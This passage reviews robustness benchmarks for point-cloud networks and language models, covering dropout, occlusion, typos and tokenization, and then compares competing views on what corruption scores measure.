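Qi and colleagues call the points that supply the maxima the critical points, $C_S$. Each feature needs only one, so there are at most $K$ critical points. Qi and colleagues proved that deleting any of the other points leaves the output unchanged. In their plots of various shapes, the critical points roughly traced each object's skeleton.

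The theorem can explain only part of why PointNet survives dropout, although it is often cited as the reason. The standard network has $K = 1{,}024$ features, as many as there are points in the cloud, so in principle every point could be critical. Even if a shape had only 20 critical points, randomly deleting half the cloud would spare all 20 about once in a million trials. Deletion on this scale therefore almost always removes some critical points, yet the network's answer usually stays the same.

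Deleting the point with the largest response often changes the maximum only slightly, because another point's response is nearly as large. Nearby points have similar coordinates, and $h$ is continuous, so they produce similar features. Suppose the five points closest to a wing tip give responses of 0.90, 0.89, 0.89, 0.87 and 0.86. Deleting the first lowers the maximum by only 0.01, and the feature changes substantially only if all five are deleted.

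More generally, let $k$ nearby points each supply nearly the same maximum. If the tester deletes every point independently with probability $q$, the chance of losing the whole group is

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ deleted})=q^k$$

For $q = 0.5$ this is $2^{-k}$, or about 3% for $k = 5$ and 0.1% for $k = 10$. If each of the 1,024 features had a group of ten points, deleting half the cloud would delete one entire group on average. Deleting 75% would delete about 58 groups, and deleting 87.5%, leaving 128 points, would delete about 269. The damage is negligible at first and then grows quickly, much like the accuracy losses in the tests above.

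An occluding object removes neighboring points together. If a lamp post hides the wing tip from the scanner, all $k$ points there are lost, whether $k$ is 5 or 500. Extra points therefore protect against independent losses but not against the loss of a whole region.

This calculation is an illustration, not a measurement of any network. Real features have groups of different sizes, losing a group lowers a maximum without erasing it, and the final network can tolerate some wrong features. But the argument explains why thinning a scan evenly does so little harm. Farthest point sampling keeps a point close to every deleted one, so a substitute is nearly always available.

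Taking a maximum should also make a network vulnerable to extra points, because one point with a high response is enough to raise the maximum. A single stray point may raise many features at once, and no number of correct points will lower them. *PointNet* reports accuracy above 80% even when a fifth of the points were outliers, but only for networks trained on data that included outliers. In two benchmarks from 2022, outliers drastically reduced the accuracy of networks without such training.

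### Missing regions

Both benchmarks follow the pattern of ImageNet-C, with a fixed list of corruptions at five levels, and both apply it to the ModelNet40 test shapes. ModelNet-C, which Ren, Pan and Liu (2022) describe in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions*, reduces the many faults of real scans to seven basic operations:

| Corruption | What it does, from the mildest to the strongest level |
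|---|---|
| Scale | stretches or squeezes each axis by a random factor of up to 1.6 to 2.0 |
| Rotate | turns the shape by a random angle of up to 6 to 30 degrees about each axis |
| Jitter | adds Gaussian noise to the coordinates, with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Drop Global | deletes 25% to 75% of the points at random |
| Drop Local | deletes 100 to 500 points in one to eight clusters |
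| Add Global | scatters 10 to 50 extra points inside the sphere |
| Add Local | adds 100 to 500 extra points in one to eight clusters |

Drop Global is ordinary point dropout that removes an exact number of points. The benchmark's mean corruption error (mCE) uses DGCNN, a widely used network from 2019, as the reference model instead of AlexNet. Developers are not allowed to train on the same corruptions.

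PointNet's results match the argument about maxima. Its accuracy fell from 90.7% on clean clouds to 87.6% under Drop Global, which was still the best Drop Global result among the nine existing architectures tested. Under Add Global, which added at most 50 stray points to the original 1,024, its accuracy was 12.1%, the worst of the nine. Its mCE was also the worst, at 142 on a scale where DGCNN scores 100.

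Per deleted point, clustered losses reduced accuracy more than scattered ones in every architecture that Ren and colleagues tested, including one of their own. Averaged over the five levels, the scattered deletions of Drop Global remove 51% of the points, and the clustered deletions of Drop Local remove 29%. Despite removing fewer points, Drop Local did more harm to PointNet (77.8% accuracy against 87.6%) and much more to PointNet++ (62.7% against 84.1%). For some networks, its total damage was similar or slightly smaller, as with DGCNN (79.3% against 75.2%).

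The other benchmark, ModelNet40-C, goes further and simulates a scanner's view. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes its 15 corruptions, of which five change the density of the points, five add noise or stray points, and five rotate or deform the shape. None is plain independent dropout. The closest are one that lowers the density in a few randomly chosen areas and "cutout", which deletes clusters of 50 neighbouring points.

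To simulate occlusion, Sun and colleagues traced rays from a viewpoint to the original surface and kept only what was visible. Their LiDAR corruption does the same but also arranges the points in lines, as a laser scanner does. Both corruptions use five viewing angles instead of five severity levels. The error rates below are averages over six architectures with standard training, without the augmentation methods that can lower them.

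| Test | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clean clouds | 7.4% |
| Reduced local density | 13.9% |
| Cutout | 14.4% |
| Occlusion | 55.0% |
| Simulated LiDAR | 71.6% |

Small gaps roughly doubled the error, while hiding the far side of an object multiplied it by more than seven, and the networks did poorly from all viewing angles. The size of this difference calls for some caution, because occlusion removes far more of the surface than a few small holes do, and the benchmark does not match the amounts removed. ModelNet-C gives a fairer comparison in this respect. Still, a scanner that stays in one place never records the far side of a solid object, so occlusion is also the more common situation.

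Newer training methods have not closed this gap. In the June 2026 comparison, DC-CCNN++ had 89.5% accuracy with only 128 points but 60.7% at the strongest occlusion setting, even though its training included occlusion. Dang and colleagues measured 51.3% for DC-CCNN and 47.8% for PointMLP at the same setting.

### Why no architecture wins everywhere

Networks that did well on one kind of corruption in ImageNet-C often did well on others, but results on point clouds are much less uniform. The next table shows the average of the error rates that Sun and colleagues published for each group of corruptions, again with standard training. The lowest error in each column is in bold.

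| Architecture | Clean | Density | Noise | Transformation | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 9.3% | **28.3%** | 32.7% | 24.0% | 28.3% |
| PointNet++ | 7.0% | 31.6% | **21.5%** | 17.6% | **23.6%** |
| DGCNN | 7.4% | 37.4% | 25.7% | 14.6% | 25.9% |
| RSCNN | 7.7% | 32.8% | 25.5% | 20.4% | 26.2% |
| PCT | 7.1% | 34.8% | 28.1% | **13.5%** | 25.5% |
| SimpleView | **6.1%** | 37.7% | 23.6% | 20.3% | 27.2% |

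A different network leads in each of the first four columns, and the most accurate network on clean clouds ranks second to last overall. These differences come mostly from how each design gathers information from neighbouring points.

PointNet processes each point separately, so changes in local density barely affect it. The same design makes it vulnerable to stray points. Its error was 93.6% under background noise, which scatters extra points around the shape. PointNet++ and RSCNN group each point with others inside a fixed radius. Stray points usually fall outside that radius, and their errors under background noise were 18.6% and 18.3%. DGCNN groups each point with a fixed number of nearest neighbours, however far away they are, so stray points can enter the group, and its error was 53.1%.

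PCT is a transformer, which relates every point to every other. Sun and colleagues suggest that this helps it with rotations and smooth deformations, which alter the whole shape but leave its local surface intact. SimpleView projects the cloud onto flat images from several directions and classifies those. Sparse points make poor images, and in the tests by Ren and colleagues, SimpleView's accuracy under Drop Global was 69.2%, the lowest of any model tested.

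According to Ren and colleagues, points at the edge of a hole lose their neighbours when the search radius is fixed, while a nearest-neighbour search finds others further away. That fits their results for Drop Local, where DGCNN, which searches for nearest neighbours, was right 79.3% of the time and PointNet++, which uses a fixed radius, 62.7%. But ModelNet40-C has the opposite result for cutout, which also deletes clusters of points. PointNet++ had an error of 10.7% and DGCNN 15.4%.

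Both tests delete clusters of neighbouring points, yet they rank the same two networks in opposite orders, possibly because the holes differ in size. Cutout removes 50 points at a time, while a single cluster in Drop Local can contain up to 500, nearly half the cloud. A fixed radius may span a small hole but not a large one. The cause remains uncertain because the two teams also trained or obtained their networks separately.

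## Character replacement: how text is corrupted and why language models stumble

A point cloud usually contains several near-duplicates of each point, but a sentence has few spare letters, and a number in an arithmetic problem may appear only once. A character replacement test, which damages some of those letters at random, takes five steps:

1. Choose which part of the prompt to corrupt, leaving out anything that must stay intact, such as instructions or equations.
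2. Choose the severity, either as a chance $p$ of changing each character or as a share $r$ of words to damage.
3. Pick the characters or words at random.
4. Replace each chosen character with a random one or with a neighbour on the keyboard.
5. Run the model on the damaged text and compare its answer with the original correct answer.

Many tests use edits related to character replacement. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) also inserted, deleted, doubled and swapped letters.

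Replacing characters with random ones does slightly more harm than replacing them with neighbouring keys, at least in older models. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much each method changed the output of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). With 5% of characters replaced, the average change was 0.54 for random characters and 0.51 for neighbouring keys. With 30% replaced, the averages were 0.88 and 0.80.

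Editing numbers can change a problem's correct answer while the test still uses the old one. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows such edits, so swapping two neighbouring characters can turn 15 into 51. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) keeps typos out of equations. GPT-5 checked 2,400 of its questions with typos or with dropped, merged or split words, and found only five that had lost crucial information. That is much better than the 74% in Tran's check of word-level edits, but Tran's judge had to decide whether the meaning was the same, not just whether the original answer still held.

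### What a 10% rate means

Some testers set the rate per character and others per word. If each character changes with probability $p$, the chance that a word of $L$ letters contains at least one error is

$$P(\text{word damaged})=1-(1-p)^L$$

For $p = 0.05$ and $L = 5$ this is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. Changing one letter in 10% of five-letter words alters 2% of the letters. The table converts some common settings, assuming five-letter words and ignoring spaces.

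| Setting | Words damaged | Letters changed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of characters | 23% | 5% |
| 30% of characters | 83% | 30% |
| One letter in 10% of words | 10% | 2% |
| One letter in 30% of words | 30% | 6% |
| One letter in 50% of words | 50% | 10% |
| Half the letters in half the words | 48% | 25% |

Chan and colleagues set their rates per character, whereas Zhu and colleagues changed one letter in 5% to 30% of words. Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, put typos in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in a question and left the answer options intact. The last row is a literal reading of the typo settings that Romanou and colleagues list. A "30% typo rate" could therefore mean that a typical sentence has a few misspelled words or hardly any intact ones.

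When Chan and colleagues replaced 5% of words with random words, GPT-2's output changed by about 0.2, compared with 0.54 when they replaced 5% of characters. A random word destroys more information than a typo does, but the character replacements damaged far more words.

### Why one letter matters

Most language models read tokens rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into these tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, but if a typo turns "explains" into "expkains", the tokenizer has to assemble the word from shorter pieces, perhaps "exp", "ka" and "ins". One wrong letter then gives the model three tokens that rarely occur together. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, typos lengthened a maths problem from 48 tokens to 63, and the small model Llama-3.1-8B answered 4 instead of 14.

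A typo changes both the letters and the way the tokenizer divides them. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* separates the two effects by keeping every letter and changing only the division, such as giving the model "prob" and "able" instead of "probable". The tests used OLMo-2 7B, an open model with published training stages. During training, the model's internal response to the unusual division moved closer to its normal response in every layer except the last, but the two never became identical.

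On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, OLMo-2 failed more often when the prompt was divided into tokens in an unusual way than when it was divided normally or contained typos. The comparison with typos was uneven because the unusual divisions produced more tokens. Still, the result shows that unfamiliar tokens can cause errors even when every letter is correct.

A model that reads single characters or bytes avoids this problem. Computers store text in bytes, and an ordinary English letter takes up one. Replacing a letter therefore changes only one unit of the input, although the model still has to infer the intended word.

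An early comparison by Moradi and Samwald gives this idea some support. They tested ELMo, which builds its representation of each word from characters, and BERT, which uses word pieces. On a task of classifying questions by type, inserting a letter lowered BERT's score from 90.4 to 77.4 and ELMo's from 84.8 to 80.4. Replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard lowered ELMo's score less than BERT's on all five tasks in the study. But ELMo scored lower than BERT on the uncorrupted text each time, and it scored higher after the replacements on only one task. The two models also differ in size, design and training, so character input may not fully explain the results.

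Zhu and colleagues consider character- and byte-aware designs among the most promising remedies for typos. But they did not test any, and neither did Romanou and colleagues, Kodavali and Singh, or Chan and colleagues, so their results cannot show how much of the damage such a design would prevent in a current model.

### Typos, swaps and filler words

The August 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues covers four open models with seven to nine billion weights: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, in three runs with different random draws. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. In PIQA, the model chooses between two ways of doing an everyday physical task, and in HellaSwag, among four ways of continuing a text. GSM8K consists of school maths problems that take several steps and have a numerical answer.

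Each model was tested on the questions in their original form, with neighbouring-key typos ("keyboard noise"), with adjacent letters swapped, and with added filler words such as "um" and "you know". At the 10% rate, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with keyboard noise and to 56.9% with swaps, but only to 84.0% with filler words. The next table averages the published scores over the four models.

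| Benchmark | Clean | Keyboard noise | Swaps | Filler words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 85.9% | 76.7% | 78.7% | 85.8% |
| PIQA | 79.7% | 63.3% | 63.4% | 79.0% |
| HellaSwag | 61.6% | 48.0% | 46.7% | 61.8% |
| GSM8K | 68.6% | 55.7% | 44.4% | 68.2% |

Filler words never lowered any model's score by more than two points on any benchmark, even though they make the prompt longer. Damaged letters lowered every score.

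Keyboard noise and swaps both removed a larger share of the four models' above-chance accuracy on PIQA than on GSM8K. Zhu and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning is the most vulnerable, which is true of swaps in percentage points, but that comparison ignores guessing. A model can get 50% on PIQA by picking at random, so the models had only 29.7 points above chance to lose, and keyboard noise removed 16.3 of them, or 55%. On GSM8K, where guessing is nearly useless, it removed 12.9 of 68.6 points, or 19%. Swaps removed about 55% on PIQA and 35% on GSM8K. With keyboard noise in 30% of words, average accuracy on GSM8K dropped to 19%, while on PIQA it was 49%, which is no better than guessing and so could not be expected to fall further.

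Swaps that alter numbers also complicate the GSM8K figures. Among problems that the models had solved in their original form, the answer became wrong in 77% of cases when a swap altered a number and in 33% when it did not. Zhu and colleagues point out that a number in a maths problem often appears only once, and the rest of the text gives no clue to it. Some of the answers counted as wrong in the 77% may be correct for the altered problem, but this cannot explain the 33%.

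The position of the damage affects accuracy. In a separate experiment with maths problems that contained an irrelevant sentence, swaps in the relevant text lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, compared with 2.5 points for swaps in an equally long irrelevant passage.

### Testing the token explanation

Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm to fragmentation, the splitting of words into unusual tokens, rather than to the extra length it adds. To separate the two, they gave Llama-3.1-8B 500 GSM8K problems in five versions, one padded with neutral words to the same length as the versions with typos.

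| Version | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 69.4% |
| Filler words | 63 | 68.6% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 66.2% |
| Keyboard noise | 62 | 64.2% |
| Swaps | 62 | 68.2% |

Accuracy was two points lower with keyboard noise than with the padding, which Zhu and colleagues take as evidence for fragmentation. But two points is only ten problems out of 500, which could be chance. Swaps also don't fit the pattern, since they split words as much as keyboard noise did, yet accuracy was two points higher than with the padding.

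Because of this exception, Zhu and colleagues rely more on a statistical analysis of 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the clean question correctly. Failures were more common when the text was more fragmented, even after they controlled for the added length. But the cases cover replacement rates from 5% to 30%, and a higher rate produces both more fragments and more wrong letters. The analysis can therefore rule out length as the main cause more easily than it can separate the effects of fragmentation and wrong letters.

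The size of the effect is also unstable. Llama-3.1-8B took GSM8K problems with a nominal 10% rate in several of the experiments, with very different results:

| Experiment | Problems | Clean | Keyboard noise | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1,000 | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% |
| Length comparison | 500 | 69.4% | 64.2% | 68.2% |
| Attempts to repair the text | 100 | 81% | 65% | 67% |
| Replacement of damaged tokens | 100 | 80% | 42% | not tested |

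Keyboard noise lowered the same model's score by 5 to 38 points across experiments. Samples of 100 problems are imprecise, but sampling error alone doesn't explain so wide a range. Some of the experiments used different questions and prompt wording, and the noise may also have changed the text more in some than in others. In the length comparison, it added three tokens to the average problem, compared with 15 in the printed example at the same rate. The results therefore show that typos harm this model, but not that a 10% rate lowers its score by 18 points.

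Fragmentation alone also does not predict harm. When Zhu and colleagues added simulated text-scanning errors to 100 GSM8K problems, these split words more than swaps did. Yet the larger Llama-3.3-70B got 91% right with scanning errors and 79% with swaps, compared with 95% on clean text. They suggest that scanning errors produce pieces the model has seen before. Another possibility is that swaps do more damage to the numbers.

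### Repairing attention and tokens separately

In a further experiment, Zhu and colleagues examined the models' attention weights, which set how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. Damaged tokens often received more attention than their share of the text would suggest. The errors could come from this misdirected attention, from the wrong tokens themselves, or from both.

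Zhu and colleagues ran each model on 100 GSM8K problems, both clean and with swaps. They then repeated the damaged run with one part repaired. In one version they inserted the attention pattern from the clean run, in another they inserted the clean tokens' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model), and in a third they inserted both. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that the repair recovered:

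$$R=\frac{A_{\text{repaired}}-A_{\text{damaged}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{damaged}}}$$

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost to swaps | 34 points | 24 points | 22 points | 14 points |
| Attention repaired | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Tokens repaired | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both repaired | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

For Llama, repairing both faults, in attention and in the tokens, recovered about 24 of the 34 lost points, while repairing attention alone lowered the score by another 14. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the two faults depend on each other, because attending to the right position doesn't help if the token there is wrong. Repairing both clearly worked for three of the models, but the result for Qwen is too uncertain to interpret, with a 95% interval from −300% to +18%.

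A run with clean attention and clean tokens should nearly match a clean run, but it recovered only 45% to 71% of the loss in those three models, so the repair itself must do some damage. One likely reason is that the damaged text has more tokens than the clean text, so the procedure copies one clean token into several positions. The same flaw may account for part of the harm from repairing attention alone.

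Correcting the text before the model reads it did not work reliably either. For Llama-3.1-8B, a spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to keyboard noise on BoolQ, but it increased the loss from swaps on GSM8K by 29%. Asking the model to correct the text itself cut its accuracy on damaged BoolQ questions from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote the passages the questions were about.

### Does longer reasoning help?

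A model that reasons at length has more chances to notice a typo, but also more steps in which to repeat a mistake. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning off and on, and concluded that reasoning amplifies the damage from keyboard noise. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the noise lowered accuracy by 9.3 points without reasoning (from 90.8% to 81.5%) and by 14.7 points with it (from 90.5% to 75.8%).

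The sample is too small to support that conclusion. GPT-5.4 answered only 100 questions per benchmark, or 400 in total. If the four averages are treated as independent samples, the difference of 5.4 points has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so chance could easily produce a gap that large. Losses were also larger with reasoning on only three of the four benchmarks. On PIQA, reasoning halved the loss, from 16 points to 8.

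Romanou and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction with a much larger sample. They gave 83,870 questions to Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a request to write out its reasoning. Typos, missing function words and extra spaces lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points without written reasoning and 2.4 points with it. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because written reasoning on request differs from GPT-5.4's built-in reasoning. Together they give little reason to expect reasoning to eliminate the problem or make it much worse.

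### Are larger models sturdier?

The October 2026 version of *Brittlebench* includes models of many sizes. The table shows their average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Clean | With typos | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 74.4% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 64.7% | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 74.0% | 7.5 |
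| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 70.0% | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 66.4% | 9.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 58.9% | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7% | 57.6% | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 34.2% | 9.3 |

Within the Qwen and Llama families, larger models lost slightly less. But GPT-5 lost as much as the smallest models. The pattern also depends on the prompt. When Romanou and colleagues added a few solved examples to it, Qwen3-32B lost 18.3 points, about twice as much as the two smaller Qwen models.

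In September 2026, Kodavali and Singh found no clear link between size and robustness in models with about 1 to 14 billion weights. Phi-4, the largest, had the biggest drop on a set of reasoning puzzles (9.8%), while the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B improved slightly. Such gains are weak evidence of robustness, because a model that already scores close to chance can't drop much further.

Kodavali and Singh also found smaller losses than Zhu and colleagues did. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, typos in up to half the words lowered the worst-affected model's accuracy by 10.6%. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B lost 17 points on PIQA with typos in only a tenth of the words. The benchmarks differ, and Kodavali and Singh kept the answer options free of typos, which may have made the questions easier to decipher.

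Chan and colleagues compared still smaller models, four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models, by how much typos disturbed their next-token predictions. With 5% of characters mistyped, GPT-2 did slightly worse, but with 30%, Qwen2.5 did. Even this comparison is approximate, because the two families use different tokenizers.

Size seems to help more when the models compared differ widely in size. Zhu and colleagues found that swaps lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 without reasoning by 5.0 points on average, compared with 13 to 17 points for their four small models. The advantage also depends on the type of edit. Llama-3.3-70B lost one point on GSM8K under keyboard noise and 13 under swaps. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are the newest commercial models in these studies, and stronger models released since may respond differently.

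A model can perform much worse on corrupted text even when it understands the text. On HumanEval, Romanou and colleagues found that word-level edits, which include typos and split words, cut Llama-3.3-70B's success rate from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models often copied errors from the prompt, such as "numbe r", into their code. A program with a broken variable name does not run even when its logic is right.

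## Five views of what a corruption score means

A drop in accuracy alone does not show whether a language model misunderstood a damaged prompt or merely copied its errors. Other corruption scores are similarly ambiguous. A mean corruption error (mCE), for example, describes one network on one list of damaged photographs, and researchers disagree about what else follows from it. Their arguments fall into five broad views, which differ mainly in what researchers want to learn from a score.

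### A broad average

Hendrycks and Dietterich expected progress on ImageNet-C to indicate "general robustness gains", because its corruptions are numerous and varied. Earlier studies had found that training on one type of blur did not protect networks against other types, so a good score on a single corruption may reflect a narrow fix. That explanation is much less plausible when a network improves on fifteen corruptions at once without training on any of them.

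A fixed list of corruptions also makes comparisons fairer. If every team chose its own noise, each could report the setting in which its method did best, or change the test after poor results. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a shared benchmark partly to prevent this.

They also defend measuring average performance rather than worst-case performance. They point out that speech recognition researchers pay more attention to street noise, background chatter and wind than to deliberate attacks, because ordinary noise is always present and remains unsolved. Testing only against attacks can hide real progress. Attackers had already found a way around one defence, Adversarial Logit Pairing, but it still made networks considerably steadier under common, random changes.

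The argument assumes that the listed corruptions can stand in for unlisted ones. Hendrycks later qualified this in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020). The paper objects to treating robustness as a single number like accuracy, since none of the methods it tested helped with every kind of change, but it maintains that gains on artificial benchmarks can carry over to real photographs.

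### Naturally different data

Real photographs differ from training photographs in scenes, objects, lighting and many other ways that nobody has listed. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, regard artificial corruptions as a good starting point because they are precisely defined and easy to apply to any image. Natural changes have no such definition because nobody designed them. A model's success on artificial corruptions indicates how well it will handle natural changes only if performance on the two is correlated, which must be shown with evidence.

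Taori and colleagues also argue that a fair comparison has to account for clean accuracy. Suppose model A gets 80% right on the standard test and 75% on naturally different data, while model B gets 90% and 76%. B is slightly better on the new data, but it lost 14 points and A lost only 5. They therefore compare each model's accuracy on the new data with what is typical for models of the same clean accuracy, and call any surplus effective robustness. A method that improves accuracy on the new data only as much as its gain in clean accuracy would predict adds no effective robustness. A method could also increase effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both test sets, so a useful method must raise accuracy on the new data as well.

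This is not a reason to abandon artificial tests. Taori and colleagues consider attacks a security problem in their own right, and they allow that a single corruption may predict performance on natural data even if an average of many does not. They also concede that their natural test sets cover only a few of the possible differences. The sets omit, for example, differences in how well the data represent demographic groups.

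Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues emphasise another weakness of natural data. Existing datasets often change the time, place and camera at once, so a drop in accuracy cannot be traced to any one of them. A corruption test changes only one thing about the photograph.

### Damage that imitates its source

Someone who accepts artificial damage may still object that testers use the wrong kind. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for text. It introduces MulTypo, a program that generates typos in 12 languages, because earlier tests took little account of how people type. Most typos involve neighbouring keys, which vary with the language's keyboard layout. People often swap two letters when their hands get out of sync, so MulTypo swaps only letters typed with different hands. Errors that users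 rarely make are a poor guide to how a chatbot will handle their messages.

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* that image damage should not be judged by appearance alone, because similar-looking damage can have different causes. Poor focus depends on the lens and the distance to the object, while motion blur depends on movement during the exposure. Camera software can also smooth a picture, often evenly across the whole frame. A network that withstands a benchmark's "Gaussian blur" may still fail on images from a moving camera.

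The cause also affects how damage worsens, which other faults accompany it and how likely it is to occur. Ideally, a corruption score weights each kind of damage by how often it occurs. This frequency is hard to estimate for "blur" without knowing its cause, but an engineer may well know how often a particular camera moves during an exposure.

Becker and colleagues call existing benchmarks effective stress tests but want the results to be easier to interpret. One reason is that severity 3 can mean far more damage in one piece of software than in another. Realism can also conflict with other requirements of a good test. For example, MulTypo never alters numbers, even though people mistype them, because the correct answers must stay valid.

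### Damage the model has never met

A corruption can be realistic and still be a poor test of generalization, the ability to handle something new. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that noise and blur were unfamiliar to networks trained only on ImageNet's uncorrupted photographs. Many newer models learn from huge collections of web images, which already include noisy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures. If one of these models gets a good ImageNet-C score, it may generalize well, or the test may only have resembled its training data.

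Li and colleagues conclude that these models need to be tested on new kinds of distortion, even highly artificial ones. They chose distortions that are rare even in web-scale collections and test an ability important for recognising objects. One distortion replaces each tile of a photograph with a small picture of similar colour, so the model has to see the whole object and ignore the details of each tile. No camera produces such an image, but deployed models meet problems that nobody foresaw and so nobody could put in a test. Li and colleagues therefore offer their benchmark as a "proxy for unseen challenges".

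The word "proxy" is the weak point, because a model might recognise a dog in a mosaic and still fail when mud covers part of the lens. Like Hendrycks and Dietterich, Li and colleagues must assume that success on their list of corruptions extends to damage outside it. The corruptions also become less novel over time. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C, but copies of its public test images could end up in a later web collection by accident.

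### Rare and worst cases

A network can score very well on average and still make mistakes that hurt people. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of stop signs. A sign may be tilted or partly hidden, and a driver should ignore one that is printed on a shirt or that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Each case is so rare that getting it wrong barely affects average accuracy, but a single error can cause a fatal crash.

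More random testing does not easily solve this. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider a system that fails once in a billion uses. The chance that a million random trials expose the fault is

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.1\%$$

If people then use the system a billion times, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. *Safety Cases* (2024), which discusses how developers can justify claiming that an AI system is safe, makes a similar point about cars. Far more cars are on the road than anyone has thoroughly stress-tested, so simple statistical estimates of reliability are insufficient.

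Carlini and colleagues recommend searching for failures rather than waiting for them. If a powerful attacker cannot make a system fail, random changes probably won't either. But this holds only for the kinds of change the attacker can make. An attacker limited to slight pixel changes will never find a failure caused by turning a stop sign upside down. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) adds that worst-case behaviour matters more as the stakes rise, but says the ultimate goal is low risk both in the worst case and on average.

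Other researchers also worry about rare failures but consider a worst-case standard too strict. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that practical networks are unlikely to meet it and that real inputs do not usually come from an attacker. They would require a network to be robust with a high, stated probability. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate the probability of failure with a sampling method designed for rare events. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, ask for robustness to most changes instead of all.

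These standards can rank the same networks differently. For a photograph $x$ with correct answer $y$, let $p(x)$ be the chance that a random corruption $c$ makes the network $f$ wrong:

$$p(x)=\mathbb{P}_{c\sim C}\big(f(c(x))\neq y\big)$$

In this invented example, network A has $p(x)=1\%$ for every photograph. Network B has $p(x)=100\%$ for one photograph in a hundred and 0% for the rest.

| Measure | Network A | Network B |
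|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy under corruption | 99% | 99% |
| Photographs it gets right under every corruption | 0% | 99% |
| Photographs it gets right under at least 98% of corruptions | 100% | 99% |

The average does not distinguish the two networks. B scores much better on a worst-case measure, while A scores slightly better on a measure that tolerates a few failures per photograph. Which network is safer depends on the use. A second picture might correct A's mistake, if the damage to each picture is independent, but B will fail on its bad photographs every time.

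A high-probability guarantee can miss individual inputs on which the network fails badly. Levene and Harris add noise to a dataset many times and report an error level that the network is expected to stay below with 95% probability. But they average the error over the dataset in each repetition, so one very large error among thousands of inputs hardly changes the result.

### Familiar or unfamiliar damage

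Most of these views are compatible, and some researchers have argued for more than one. Hendrycks has supported both broad averages and tests of rare events, and Carlini has supported both tests on natural data and worst-case tests. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* also calls for artificial data that share the structure of real rare events, and suggests that systems made robust to the worst case may also handle random extremes better.

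Worst-case and average-case measures can also serve different purposes. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) recommends worst-case measures for security and average-case measures for understanding and debugging a model. Wang and colleagues likewise present their average over random noise as a complement to worst-case testing. According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), worst-case robustness can even serve as a proxy for robustness to some common corruptions, if measured properly.

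Realism and novelty are harder to reconcile. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted corruptions that were common in real images but new to the network. In 2019 a tester could have both, because the usual training photographs contained few of these corruptions. Li and colleagues think that models trained on web images have probably seen every realistic corruption. If they are right, making a test more realistic also makes it more familiar to the model, and testers have to decide whether realism or novelty matters more.

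Zhao and colleagues found that models generally performed better on MulTypo's typos than on less realistic ones, possibly because the training text contained similar slips. For a company that runs a chatbot, that earlier exposure is useful because its customers will make the same slips and the model will fail less often in use. But it makes the test unsuitable for a researcher who wants to know whether the model can handle unfamiliar text.

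Some damage may still be both realistic and new. Becker and colleagues include faults in a camera's electronics, which can look quite different from the standard corruptions. People probably post few such pictures online, though this is a guess.

### Four disputed questions

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions:

1. Do corruption scores predict accuracy on naturally different data?
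2. Does random damage resemble real damage closely enough to give similar results?
3. Do good scores come from generalization or from earlier exposure?
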